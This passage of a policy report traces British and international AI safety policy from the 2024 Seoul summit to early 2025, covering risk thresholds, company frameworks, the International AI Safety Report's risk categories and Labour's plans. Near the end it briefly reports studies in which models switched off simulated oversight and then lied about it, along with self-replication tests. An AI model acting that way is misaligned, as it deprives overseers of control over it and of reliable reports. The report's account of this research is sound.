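| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 21 May | 16 companies, joined by four more in February 2025 | Company safety frameworks with thresholds |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 22 May | 27 countries and the European Union | Severe risks, innovation and inclusivity |

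The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) contains all three agreements between governments. Sunak and the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, chaired the leaders' meeting on the first day. In the Declaration, the leaders called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals", whereas the Bletchley Park summit had been, at least in name, about safety alone. They wanted to address "the broad range of risks from AI" but gave no examples, and much of their text is about benefits, such as narrower digital divides and progress on the UN's development goals.

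The Statement of Intent is more practical. It lists steps the same leaders might take together, such as sharing information about what models can do, monitoring harms and safety incidents, and building tests and data sets. It qualifies most of these with "may" or "as appropriate" and ends with a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". The leaders did not say which risks the network should study.

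This was the origin of the international network of AI safety institutes. According to *The AI Safety Institute International Network*, an analysis by the American think tank CSIS, US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo launched it at the summit. Its ten initial members included Kenya, which had signed only the Ministerial Statement, but not Germany or Italy, which had signed the Statement of Intent. The network first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, the dates given in the UK government's *UK to bring global AI developers together ahead of AI Action Summit*. Its members have since renamed it.

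China took part in the ministers' session but did not sign the Ministerial Statement. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications listed China among the governments present but not among those that adopted the statement (*Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation*, 2024). British officials stressed that China had "engaged in today's discussions on AI safety", and MLex reported that it was not part of the agreements (*Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit*, 2024). None of them gave a reason. China did sign the next summit's text, in Paris, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy. One Chinese company, Zhipu.ai, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Brazil, which like China had signed the Bletchley Declaration, is also missing from the ministers'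 list.

### The first severe risk: chemical and biological weapons

Ministers set out the two severe risks in paragraphs 1.3 and 1.4 of their statement. They recognised in paragraph 1.3 that a severe risk could come from a model's capability "to meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons and their means of delivery.

This is the part of misuse that DSIT had discussed as dual-use science, with two limits. The AI must "meaningfully" assist, but ministers did not say how much help would count, a question AISI's human uplift studies also address. The help must also go to "non-state actors", which leaves out governments that use AI in their own weapons programmes. That fits the law the ministers cited, including UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which obliges states to keep such weapons from non-state actors.

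Ministers also called for judging a model's capabilities "in context and without appropriate mitigations". Under this approach, a model that could help to make a nerve agent may pose a severe risk even if its safeguards currently stop it from doing so. Whether those safeguards are good enough to allow the model's release is a separate question.

### The second severe risk: evading human oversight

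In paragraph 1.4 ministers recognised a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight" as another possible source of severe risk. They listed three ways this could happen: circumvention of safeguards, manipulation and deception, and autonomous replication and adaptation without explicit human approval.

The paragraph closely matches the second of DSIT's two routes to loss of control, in which AI systems work against human control, though the statement never uses the phrase "loss of control". DSIT thought a system would need both the disposition and the capabilities, whereas ministers wrote "capability or propensity", so either could be enough to warrant concern. Ministers kept manipulation and self-copying from the skills DSIT had named but replaced hacking with the circumvention of safeguards.

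The Seoul documents barely mention DSIT's other route, the gradual handover of decisions to AI. Ministers listed "meaningful human oversight" as both a general principle and a safeguard, which could help against overreliance. But they described the severe risk in terms of what a model does. The Bletchley Declaration and AISI's first testing plans had the same gap.

The ministers' wording on agentic models is more cautious than in their paragraph on weapons. They called for more empirical data on models with "highly advanced agentic capabilities", but accepted that governments and developers must prevent the models' "misuse or misalignment". The Bletchley roundtable on loss of control had reached much the same position.

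### The missing cyberattacks

Neither paragraph mentions cyberattacks. This is the most surprising omission, because the government's scope note for Bletchley Park, the Bletchley Declaration and AISI's test programme had all put cyber risk next to biological risk. The closest reference in the whole statement is to a model's robustness against "malicious adversarial attacks", which are attacks on AI, not attacks using it. The companies' commitments mention cybersecurity only as a way to protect unreleased model weights.

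Ministers did not explain the omission. They relied heavily on existing treaties that ban chemical and biological weapons. No comparable treaty bans cyber weapons, which many governments possess. That may have made agreement harder, though this is only a guess. The ministers also did not claim that their list was complete. In its press release of 22 May, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit*, the UK government wrote that severe risks "could include" the two on the list.

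Most companies included cyberattacks in their own safety policies, although the Seoul documents had omitted them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the 12 company policies that existed in December 2025. Ten covered cyberattacks by name, an eleventh, from Cohere, covered malware, and only the policy of the Korean firm Naver mentioned neither. The omission therefore had little effect on what developers tested for, and AISI continued to test for cyber offence.

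### What became of societal harms

In the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) programme, the ministers' second session was about resilience against AI's "negative social and economic impacts". Officials listed energy and environmental threats, labour market impacts, mass production of misinformation and disinformation, and the strengthening of "unethical bias". The agenda covered all three of the 2023 societal harms and added the environment. The Japanese ministry's account confirms that participants discussed the labour market and false information, but it does not mention bias.

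The Ministerial Statement included little of this as a description of harm. Ministers opened the safety section with the need to guard against "the full spectrum of AI risks", but did not say what those risks were. They listed privacy, accountability and transparency among their principles.

The individual subjects appear, if at all, in the parts on innovation and inclusivity. Ministers welcomed efforts to retrain workers to use AI confidently, and hoped that AI would "reduce the burden on employees", but did not mention that it might take their jobs. They asked developers to consider energy use. The closest they came to mentioning the information environment was a promise to improve digital literacy.

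The Seoul documents do not mention bias. They contain commitments to share AI's benefits fairly, including with vulnerable groups, and to reflect social, cultural and linguistic diversity when people design and use AI. These aims overlap with fairness, but a lender could support all of them while its model rejects too many applicants from one ethnic group.

The Bletchley signatories had recognised a need to address fairness and bias mitigation, so the Seoul text is narrower on this point. Ministers planned to develop thresholds only for severe risks, and rewriting other harms as hopes for skills and fair access left nothing to measure or forbid. They agreed the text about six weeks before Labour took over from Sunak's government. Britain was not solely responsible, since 27 governments agreed the text and South Korea was an equal host. Britain also offered money at the summit for research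 on society's resilience.

The companies' commitments gave societal harms a minor role. In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, reproduces, they promised to "prioritize research on societal risks" and to help users recognise AI-generated audio and images. Both promises appear in a list of good practices, separate from the rules on thresholds. According to METR's comparison, Cohere and Nvidia later went further and included unlawful discrimination among the risks in their own policies.

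### What a threshold is

A threshold is a point, fixed in advance, beyond which a developer or a government must do more to reduce a danger. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, distinguish four main kinds:

- A *risk threshold* combines the probability of a harm with its severity. American aviation rules, for example, allow failures that would prevent a safe landing at most about once in a billion flight hours.
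- A *capability threshold* refers to what a model can do and the protections this calls for. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education to make and use weapons of mass destruction.
- A *training compute threshold* refers to the amount of calculation that went into building a model. The European Union's AI Act has one at 10²⁵ operations.
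- A *red line* marks a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards.

Risk thresholds express most directly what people care about, but they require an estimate of how often something will go wrong. Aviation can base this estimate on decades of accident records, while frontier AI has few past incidents and changes with every new model. Developers therefore mostly base their thresholds on capabilities, which they can test. But *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) pointed out a month after the summit that nobody knows whether a given capability threshold keeps the risk at an acceptable level.

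### What the companies promised

Nine of the 16 companies were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework would set thresholds beyond which the company would consider severe risks "intolerable" unless it had adequately mitigated them.

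Under such a framework, the company assesses a model before release and, where appropriate, before and during training. It checks whether the model has crossed a threshold or is getting close. If so, the company applies mitigations, such as changing the model's behaviour or guarding its weights, and estimates the remaining risk. It may continue developing or deploying the model only if that risk stays below the threshold. If mitigations cannot keep it there, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

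Donelan described these in the press release as "thresholds of risk beyond which they won't release their models". This is a little too strong, because a company may release a model with a dangerous capability if it judges its safeguards good enough. Computer Weekly's headline for its *AI Seoul Summit* report, that the 27 nations were to set "red lines", is also stronger than the text. The term has no settled meaning, but under the definition in the survey above, neither the ministers nor the companies promised a red line, since both made everything depend on mitigations.

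Each company has wide discretion over its thresholds, which may be based on the model's capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model. Companies agree to take input from "trusted actors", including their home governments, only "as appropriate", and they may withhold commercially sensitive information. They must explain how they chose each threshold and give examples of intolerable situations, but the commitments do not name any dangers or specify which risks are severe. Ministers named two dangers but did not set thresholds for them.

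Nvidia, Magic AI and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 7 February 2025, bringing the total to 20 signatories (MLex, 2025). METR counted 12 published policies in December 2025, so eight signatories were ten months past the deadline. All three Chinese signatories were among the eight, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The others were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics and the Technology Innovation Institute. Of the 12 policies, nine contained capability thresholds and eight set conditions for halting development.

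Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the same 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The criteria are demanding for a young field, and the scores reflect companies' written policies, which may differ from what they do. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any condition that an outsider could check, a vagueness carried over from the Seoul text.

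Britain has no power to enforce the promises. Asked in summer 2025 how the government would make signatories honour them, the Labour minister Feryal Clark wrote that it expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements" and that AISI was in discussions with the major developers (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Lawmakers elsewhere have gone further. California requires large developers to publish and comply with a framework, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for measurable tiers of risk.

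### The proposals that ministers promised

Ministers made a parallel promise at the end of their statement. They planned to work with companies, civil society and academics to identify the thresholds at which the risk from frontier AI "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations", and to define the capabilities that could pose such risks. They had "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the French summit. This did not commit them to any particular threshold, and barely committed them to making a proposal. Saqib Bhatti, a junior technology minister, put it more firmly on 23 May, when he told the Commons that countries had "agreed to set thresholds", according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

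Some work on thresholds followed, mostly through the OECD. It opened a public consultation that summer, and from mid-September to mid-October 2024 researchers ran the survey that Schuett and colleagues later published. They invited 379 experts, and asked the 166 who took part to respond to 98 statements. Participants broadly agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone and that outsiders should be able to verify them, but disagreed on how to justify any specific threshold. The researchers warned that the questionnaire may have made thresholds look desirable, because it included no direct question about whether they were the right tool.

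Experts raised that doubt when they discussed the early results in November 2024. According to the OECD (2025) meeting summary, participants said that thresholds suit dangers that rise steeply beyond some value, giving speed limits as an example, but may be a poor fit in other settings. Some added that measurement can at best establish how much risk there is, and that how much to tolerate is a question of values.

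Britain stayed involved after the change of government. In November 2024 AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, held a conference in San Francisco on the companies' frameworks and invited suggestions on how to set thresholds. On 7 February 2025 AISI and the OECD ran a two-hour session near Paris as an official side event of the French summit. *Thresholds for Frontier AI*, the OECD's announcement of the session, explicitly referred to the ministers' ambition from Seoul. The speakers included AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, staff from Google DeepMind and Meta, and Rumman Chowdhury, who had worked on societal impacts for the Taskforce.

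The session came closest to delivering the promised proposals, but it produced none. According to the OECD's account, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, participants noted that developers had converged on thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy, and some warned against groupthink about which risks mattered. Others doubted that the precise probabilities used in aviation could be applied to a general-purpose technology, although someone objected that the nuclear industry had also been new when it began to discuss thresholds. The account ends with open questions, including how to measure each kind of threshold and what to do when a model crosses one.

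There is no sign that the 27 governments put forward a joint proposal before the Paris summit. Outsiders were still asking for one when *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) called on the summit's participants and the network of institutes to provide clear thresholds. In August 2025, Schuett and colleagues wrote that it remained unclear which thresholds would be appropriate. In September 2026, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traced the effort back to Seoul and judged that the definitions were still largely qualitative or based on capabilities.

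## How the International AI Safety Report regrouped the risks, 2024 to 2026

Governments meeting in Seoul in May 2024 received the first version of a scientific review that Britain had commissioned at Bletchley Park, now called the *International AI Safety Report*. The governments described two severe risks, while the report covered thirteen kinds of risk, including bias, job losses and damage to the environment. It kept most of what DSIT had put under its three headings in October 2023, but sorted it into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. In February 2026 the report cut the thirteen kinds to eight, and bias was among those dropped.

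### Who commissioned the review and who controls it

Sunak proposed the review a week before the Bletchley Park summit. In the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), he told delegates that he took the idea from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, through which scientists assess climate research for governments. The countries at the summit agreed to support the review. In the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), ministers named Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist in Montreal, as chair. They promised a "narrowly defined scope" limited to research on frontier AI, and ruled out policy recommendations. The review was to complement work at the UN, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI.

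Three months later the UK government published the rules in *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). The chair has the final say on the scope, the choice of writers and the wording. A panel of experts, nominated by the UN and the countries at Bletchley Park, comments on drafts. If the panel cannot agree, the chair decides, and members who still object can have their views noted in the report. Governments have less power here than on the climate panel, where they approve the main summaries line by line.

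AISI hosts the secretariat. Under the 2024 rules, its staff recruit the writers, advise the chair on whom to pick, convene the panel, coordinate the edits that follow its comments and suggest how to make the text useful to policymakers. These duties could let staff influence the text without drafting it. By 2026 the secretariat had nine people from AISI and five from Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal. Bengio wrote in his forewords to the first two editions that the government's agreement to the scientists' complete independence had been important to him. The UK government said in a January 2025 press release that it would provide the secretariat until the report had a suitable long-term international home, and AISI was still hosting it a year later.

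### Three editions

In the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* of May 2024, Bengio (2024) and 74 other experts divided the risks by how the harm comes about. Malicious use covers harm that someone intends, and malfunctions cover harm that a system causes without its user intending it. Systemic risks come from the spread of the technology through society, even if each system works as designed.

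The International AI Safety Report uses the term "general-purpose AI" instead of "frontier AI", though it too covers only systems at least as capable as the best of the day. Its term is a little wider than the British one because it includes models that do many tasks within one science. The 2026 edition therefore lists AlphaFold 3, a later version of AlphaFold, the protein model that DSIT's definition had left out.

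The interim report covers four topics under malicious use: fake content that harms individuals, disinformation, cyber offence and dual-use science. Under malfunctions, it covers products that don't do what people expect, bias, and loss of control. The systemic group is the longest and covers labour markets, the global divide in AI research, market concentration, the environment, privacy and copyright. A separate section covers factors that worsen many risks at once, such as competitive pressure to release products early and the difficulty of making systems behave as intended.

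The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 (Bengio, 2025), kept all thirteen topics and mostly changed their labels. "Dual use science" became biological and chemical attacks, and "disinformation" disappeared from the title of the section on manipulating public opinion. The report moved the aggravating factors to the chapter on managing risk and added a section on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. It also reported more evidence of bias than in May 2024, including evidence of subtler forms.

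The larger change came in February 2026, when *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) dropped bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, and stopped giving the global divide and market concentration their own sections. It added one topic, risks to human autonomy, which covers overreliance on AI and emotional attachment to chatbots. Bengio wrote in his foreword that, after extensive consultation, the report had narrowed its scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier of what AI can do, where uncertainty is high and careful analysis most useful.

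### The two groupings compared

The table shows where the interim report and the 2026 edition put each of the risks in DSIT's paper. The January 2025 edition places them as the interim report does.

| Risk | DSIT, October 2023 | Interim report, May 2024 | Second full report, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False information from unreliable models | Societal harms | Malfunctions | Malfunctions |
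| Labour market disruption | Societal harms | Systemic risks | Systemic risks |
| Bias and unfairness | Societal harms | Malfunctions | No section |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Misuse | Malicious use | Malicious use |
| Cyberattacks | Misuse | Malicious use | Malicious use |
| Deliberate disinformation | Misuse | Malicious use | Malicious use |
| AI systems acting against human control | Loss of control | Malfunctions | Malfunctions |
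| People handing over decisions | Loss of control | Malfunctions | Partly under systemic risks |

The International AI Safety Report keeps the misuse category almost unchanged under a new name. It splits up the societal harms category and lists loss of control as one of several malfunctions, no longer under its own heading.

The International AI Safety Report regrouped the risks because DSIT's 2023 framing mixed causes with outcomes. Misuse is defined by its cause, a person with bad intentions. Loss of control is an outcome, which might follow from malice, a training error or years of delegating to AI for convenience. Societal harms are also outcomes, grouped together because society at large suffers them. The report tried to sort by cause throughout. A chatbot that invents a legal precedent and an agent that resists shutdown both belong under malfunctions, because in both cases the system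 does something nobody intended.

DSIT had come close to this idea in its remarks on bias and alignment, but it still grouped bias with job losses, though the two have little in common except that both are social problems. Under DSIT's headings, a government could drop societal harms as a block, as ministers in Seoul nearly did. Under the later scheme, anyone who wants to keep loss of control and drop bias has to split the malfunctions group. The 2026 report did this, based on how new and uncertain each risk was.

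Some risks are hard to sort by cause. The 2026 report acknowledges that someone could deliberately build or instruct a system to undermine human control, which would make loss of control a malicious use. It also discusses sycophantic chatbots and emotional dependence under malicious use, in its section on influence and manipulation, although the developers of such products usually don't intend to manipulate users. Evidence can also move between categories. A study of people writing with a biased language model, which DSIT had cited under loss of control, appears to be cited in the 2026 report as evidence about manipulation, with a shift in beliefs of 13 percentage points.

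Of the risks in the report, the gradual handover of decisions to AI moved the most. The May 2024 report still included "pressures to delegate decisions" among the causes of loss of control. The 2026 report limits that section to *active* loss of control, in which AI systems themselves undermine oversight. It describes overreliance as *passive* loss of control and covers it partly in the section on human autonomy. DSIT had treated the two routes together, and the 2026 layout makes the link between them harder to see.

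### Descent or convergence

Some evidence, including Britain's role in the review, suggests that Bengio's groups are a revision of DSIT's. Paul Christiano and Arvind Narayanan, two of the eight experts who had commented on DSIT's paper, were senior advisers on the interim report. Marietje Schaake, who chaired the Bletchley Park table on societal risks, has advised on all three editions. The interim report's malicious use topics closely follow DSIT's misuse list and include the phrase "dual use science". The report also sets aside factors common to many risks, much as DSIT had done.

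However, the chair, Yoshua Bengio, had full authority over the report's scope and thanked his international panel for "initially shaping" it. The interim report's executive summary presents the three categories as its own classification and does not credit DSIT. Four of the report's topics (privacy, copyright, the environment and the global divide) were not among DSIT's societal harms. People could also easily arrive at the division into abuse, accident and side effect independently, since it would work for cars or pesticides.

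Most likely, the report drew some of its topics from the British process, but not the way it grouped them. The overlap in topics is only weak evidence of that influence, because two teams reviewing the same research within seven months will find many of the same dangers.

The clearest textual link is to the Bletchley Declaration. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues justified their narrower scope by quoting its sentence about "particular safety risks" at the frontier, and they left fairness, human rights and privacy to other assessments, including one by a new UN scientific panel. The British government had reasoned the same way in September 2023, so after two broader editions the report came close to the government's original division of labour. However, it still covered labour markets, which the government had left out of the summit's scope.

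### The evidence in the 2026 edition

The International AI Safety Report 2026 covers research published before December 2025. It describes the evidence as robust for some risks, such as harm from AI-generated media, while for others the evidence came from laboratory studies, modelling and theory.

Malicious use has the most documented cases. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate images of them without consent. In one study, listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time. In another, participants mistook GPT-4o's text for a human's 77% of the time after a five-minute conversation. The International AI Safety Report warned that there are no reliable statistics on how common such harms are, because most of the evidence comes from databases of reported incidents.

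In an experiment with 25,982 people, AI-written text shifted opinions on policy by 9 percentage points and human-written text by 8. On social media, however, only around 1% of the content flagged as misleading was classified as AI-generated. One plausible explanation in the report is that getting people to see a message costs more than writing it. The low share weakens the 2023 worry about the volume of AI-generated misleading content, at least for now.

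The International AI Safety Report drew on both tests and field reports to assess cyberattacks. In one competition, an AI system found 77% of the vulnerabilities organisers had planted in real software. In November 2025, an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90% of the work of an intrusion, with people stepping in at critical decisions. According to the report, AI was not known to have carried out any real-world attack from start to finish, and it was unclear whether AI had increased the overall number of attacks.

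The figures on biological weapons measure knowledge more than danger. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. A recent study found that a model without safeguards, compared with internet access alone, substantially helped people with tasks that stand in for the steps of acquiring a bioweapon. Earlier studies had found little or no effect. Law and secrecy limit what researchers can test. A survey of 375 specialised biological AI tools, which often lie outside the large companies' safeguards, found that only 3% had any safeguards.

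Under malfunctions, one study found potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. Loss of control has no comparable rate of harm because, according to the International AI Safety Report, current systems lack the necessary capabilities. The evidence is limited to warning signs. Models told to reach a goal "at all costs" switched off simulated oversight and then gave false accounts of what they had done, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. AISI supplied some of the data from its tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself to new machines. The models did well at obtaining computing power and less consistently at other steps. Neither of the two severe risks named by the Seoul ministers rests on recorded harm, so estimates of their size call for caution, but that is a poor reason to ignore them.

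The International AI Safety Report cites an estimate that AI could affect the tasks in about 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones. This measures exposure and does not predict job losses. Two national studies, from Denmark and the United States, found no effect on overall employment, but limited effects have appeared in parts of the labour market. Four months after the release of ChatGPT, writing jobs on one freelance platform had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. In Britain, firms highly exposed to AI have slowed hiring, particularly for junior posts. DSIT's short, hedged passage on labour markets from 2023 therefore holds up fairly well, although it did not single out the young. The evidence on human autonomy is thinner. Companion apps have tens of millions of users, a small share of whom show signs of greater loneliness.

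### Societal risks and British users

For almost two years the review was the broadest of the documents that came out of Bletchley Park. Its interim report had sections on bias and labour markets, published in the same month that ministers in Seoul did not count either among the severe risks. The first full edition followed in January 2025, a few weeks before the Paris summit and AISI's change of name. AISI staff administered the review, but the model tests AISI published in 2024 had skipped societal impacts and so covered a narrower range of risks.

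That contrast weakened in February 2026. The second full report covers two of DSIT's three societal harms, job losses and unreliable information, but has no section on bias. The independent writers had full discretion over the content, and nothing in Bengio's explanation suggests pressure from the British government.

British ministers have mostly used the report to introduce summits. Michelle Donelan, who said she had commissioned it, expected it to "play a substantial role" in the Seoul discussions, according to a UK government press release of May 2024. Peter Kyle, Labour's technology secretary, wrote a joint foreword with his French counterpart in 2025, and the AI minister Kanishka Narayan wrote one in 2026. In Parliament, DSIT presented the report to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, as a "scientific evidence base for policymakers globally". Ministers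 appear to have rarely cited it to justify a particular British rule or budget. This is partly because the report is not allowed to make recommendations, so a minister can endorse all of it without committing to anything in it.

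## Labour's first months and the unsigned Paris statement, July 2024 to February 2025

Labour won the general election of 4 July 2024 with a manifesto that promised a law covering the companies building the most powerful AI models. The Conservatives had argued for such a law but had not committed to one. By late February 2025 Labour had still not published a bill, and it had refused to sign the closing statement of the third international summit, in Paris.

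### The promised law

Labour promised in its manifesto to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" and to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes, as quoted in Computer Weekly. Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary after the election, had said in February 2024 that a Labour government would legally require companies to share their test data, according to *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*, an analysis by the law firm Bird & Bird. The newsletter Transformer reported just after the election that he also wanted to put AISI on "a statutory footing", meaning that it would rest on an Act of Parliament and not just on a ministerial decision.

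*A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the Sunak government's February 2024 response to the white paper consultation, had already made the case for "targeted, binding requirements" on developers of highly capable general-purpose models. It left the timing open.

Labour's wording soon became vaguer. In the King's Speech of 17 July, in which the monarch reads out the government's plans for new laws, ministers promised only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models, as Euronews (2024) reported. The programme had more than 35 bills but included no specific law on AI models, according to Reuters' *Britain's new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models* (2024). Bird & Bird found that the briefing notes didn't set out the content of the requirements either.

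Kyle was clearer at a Financial Times conference in November 2024. He called the voluntary testing agreement with developers "a good code" that was working, and said the bill would make such agreements legally binding, according to the newspaper's report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Will Legislate Against AI Risks in Next Year, Pledges Kyle*. The bill would also turn AISI into an arm's-length body, a public organisation that ministers fund but do not run from day to day. Kyle told technology firms that the bill would deal only with the most advanced models and that he did not want a "Christmas tree bill", one to which everybody adds an extra measure, Computing reported. In December he assured MPs that the testing conditions would not get stricter once they became law (Hersey, 2024, *UK's AI safety code won't be stricter when made law*).

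Even a law that only copied the voluntary agreement would have required developers to take part. Making AISI independent would also have mattered, because it was part of DSIT and ministers could change its name and emphasis by press release, as they did on 14 February 2025.

### Which headings the bill would have covered

Ministers published no draft of the bill in these months, so its scope can only be inferred. Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* said the bill was meant to calm fears that AI could endanger humanity or that "nefarious actors" could misuse it. AISI would test new models to guard against both. These fears correspond to loss of control and misuse in DSIT's 2023 paper, although misuse could also endanger humanity.

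In the House of Lords on 21 November 2024, a minister similarly linked the binding requirements to the approach of "true artificial general intelligence", usually understood to mean AI that can match people at most intellectual work, and added that "we are not there yet". The law would build on the voluntary commitments from Bletchley Park and Seoul, according to Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024). The companies' promises in Seoul were mainly about severe risks. None of these accounts of the bill mentions biased decisions, unreliable information or job losses.

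The deepfake ban, the other half of the manifesto sentence, went into a different law. According to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions*, Kyle told the Commons that the government would amend its Data (Use and Access) Bill to make creating non-consensual deepfakes illegal. DSIT had classed sextortion as misuse in 2023, and these deepfakes fit most naturally under the same heading.

Labour's legislative promises covered misuse and, less explicitly, loss of control, but not societal harms. However, a duty to submit models for testing would not determine what the tests covered. In November 2024 AISI's tests included "impacts on society", and with guaranteed access it could have chosen to examine a new model for bias. *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, from the Tony Blair Institute, the former Labour prime minister's think tank, warned that there was "no consensus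 around which risks are most pressing to address".

Labour's timetable for AI legislation slipped gradually. In November 2024 Kyle promised legislation within the next year. Tech Monitor wrote that he would present the bill in the current parliamentary session, while the version on Slashdot said "the current parliament", which could last until 2029. In January 2025 the government promised a consultation for that spring. On 24 February The Guardian's *UK delays plans to regulate AI* (2025) reported that ministers had delayed the plans as they sought to align with the Trump administration. According to Computing, no bill was expected before the summer. Labour had still not filled the regulatory gap it had promised to fill when *From Turing to Tomorrow* reviewed British regulation in mid-2025.

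### The Laboratory for AI Security Research

While the bill waited, the government started a new research body with a narrower purpose. On 25 November 2024 Pat McFadden, a senior Cabinet Office minister, announced the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) at a NATO conference on cyber defence in London. His address, *Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster's speech*, was mostly about Russian cyberattacks and came to AI near the end. He spoke of a "new AI arms race" and said the technology had immense potential but could also be "weaponised against us". He gave the example of North Korea, which the United States had publicly accused of using AI to develop malware faster and to look for security gaps.

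McFadden addressed the cyberattack part of misuse. He was mainly worried about hostile governments, naming Russia, China, Iran and North Korea, whereas the Bletchley Park summit and the ministers in Seoul had concentrated on non-state actors. He did not mention AI systems escaping human control or societal harms.

The official announcement also treated AI as a tool of the British state. According to Security World Market's *UK aims to stay one step ahead*, AI would help build better cyber defences and let intelligence agencies collect and analyse more useful information. LASR's own description, *Mitigating AI Security Risks to Support National Security and Economic Growth*, gives the laboratory's aim as detecting, disrupting and deterring threats "to and from AI" while supporting commercial advantage. In 2023, AISI's founding paper had used the term "AI security" for threats to AI.

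LASR started small, with £8.2 million from the government's Integrated Security Fund, which the government hoped industry would add to. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford University to Lead AI Security Research Through New National Laboratory Partnership*, five departments would take on ten doctoral students, and a university centre would study AI supply chains and how well prepared the country was.

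AISI's place in LASR was unclear. McFadden did not mention the institute. Markson (2024), in *Government launches Laboratory for AI Security Research*, listed it as a partner alongside the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, the National Cyber Security Centre and the defence ministry's science laboratory, but Oxford's list leaves it out. *UK points LASR at AI-based threats to national security* (2024) remarked that AISI already seemed to cover much of the same ground. The two bodies did differ in their allies. LASR looked first to NATO and the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, while AISI's international network included Kenya as a founding member.

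LASR's initial budget was almost the same as the £8.5 million for systemic safety grants, which Labour had opened to applicants the month before. So at this stage the government was adding security research while keeping the societal research it had inherited.

### The AI Opportunities Action Plan

Within days of the election, the government asked Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had helped prepare the Bletchley Park summit, to write a plan for AI. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) appeared on 13 January 2025 with 50 recommendations, mostly about computing power, data, skills and the use of AI in public services. Clifford recommended increasing publicly controlled AI computing capacity at least twentyfold by 2030. He also recommended creating a unit to help British companies reach the frontier of AI, so that the country would be "an AI maker, not an AI taker".

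Clifford focused mainly on the risk of doing too little. He judged that the dangers of underinvesting and underpreparing "seem much greater than the risks from the opposite", and called this an asymmetric bet. If AI progress slowed, Britain would still benefit from better infrastructure and a more skilled workforce. If it continued, a country without a stake in AI would leave decisions about science, technology and work to others.

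The argument is sound on investment, but it covers only economic outcomes and political influence. It leaves out the harms in DSIT's 2023 paper, since a British-built model could help a terrorist or discriminate against a job applicant as easily as an imported one. Clifford's best answer is that whoever builds the systems also decides on "their approach to safety". That gives Britain a safety reason to want its own frontier companies, provided it uses its influence for that purpose.

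In the part on regulation, he asked the government to protect citizens, particularly marginalised groups, from "the most significant risks presented by AI" without blocking the technology's potential. He did not say which risks these were, and did not use the terms misuse, loss of control or bias. He came closest to DSIT's headings on the labour market, where he expected AI to replace some jobs, augment many and create an unknown number of new ones. This forecast was about as cautious as DSIT's in 2023, but he went further on remedies by asking for more opportunities to retrain.

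In 2023 Sunak's government had left bias and similar problems to domestic policy, which relied on existing regulators. Clifford recommended that those regulators report every year on how they had enabled innovation and growth through AI. If that did not work, he suggested considering a central body with a "higher risk tolerance", whose trial licences for AI products could override the rules of individual sectors. The regulators responsible for dealing with unfair or unreliable AI in hiring, lending and medicine would then also have come under pressure to promote AI. The government agreed to request the annual reports rather than require them.

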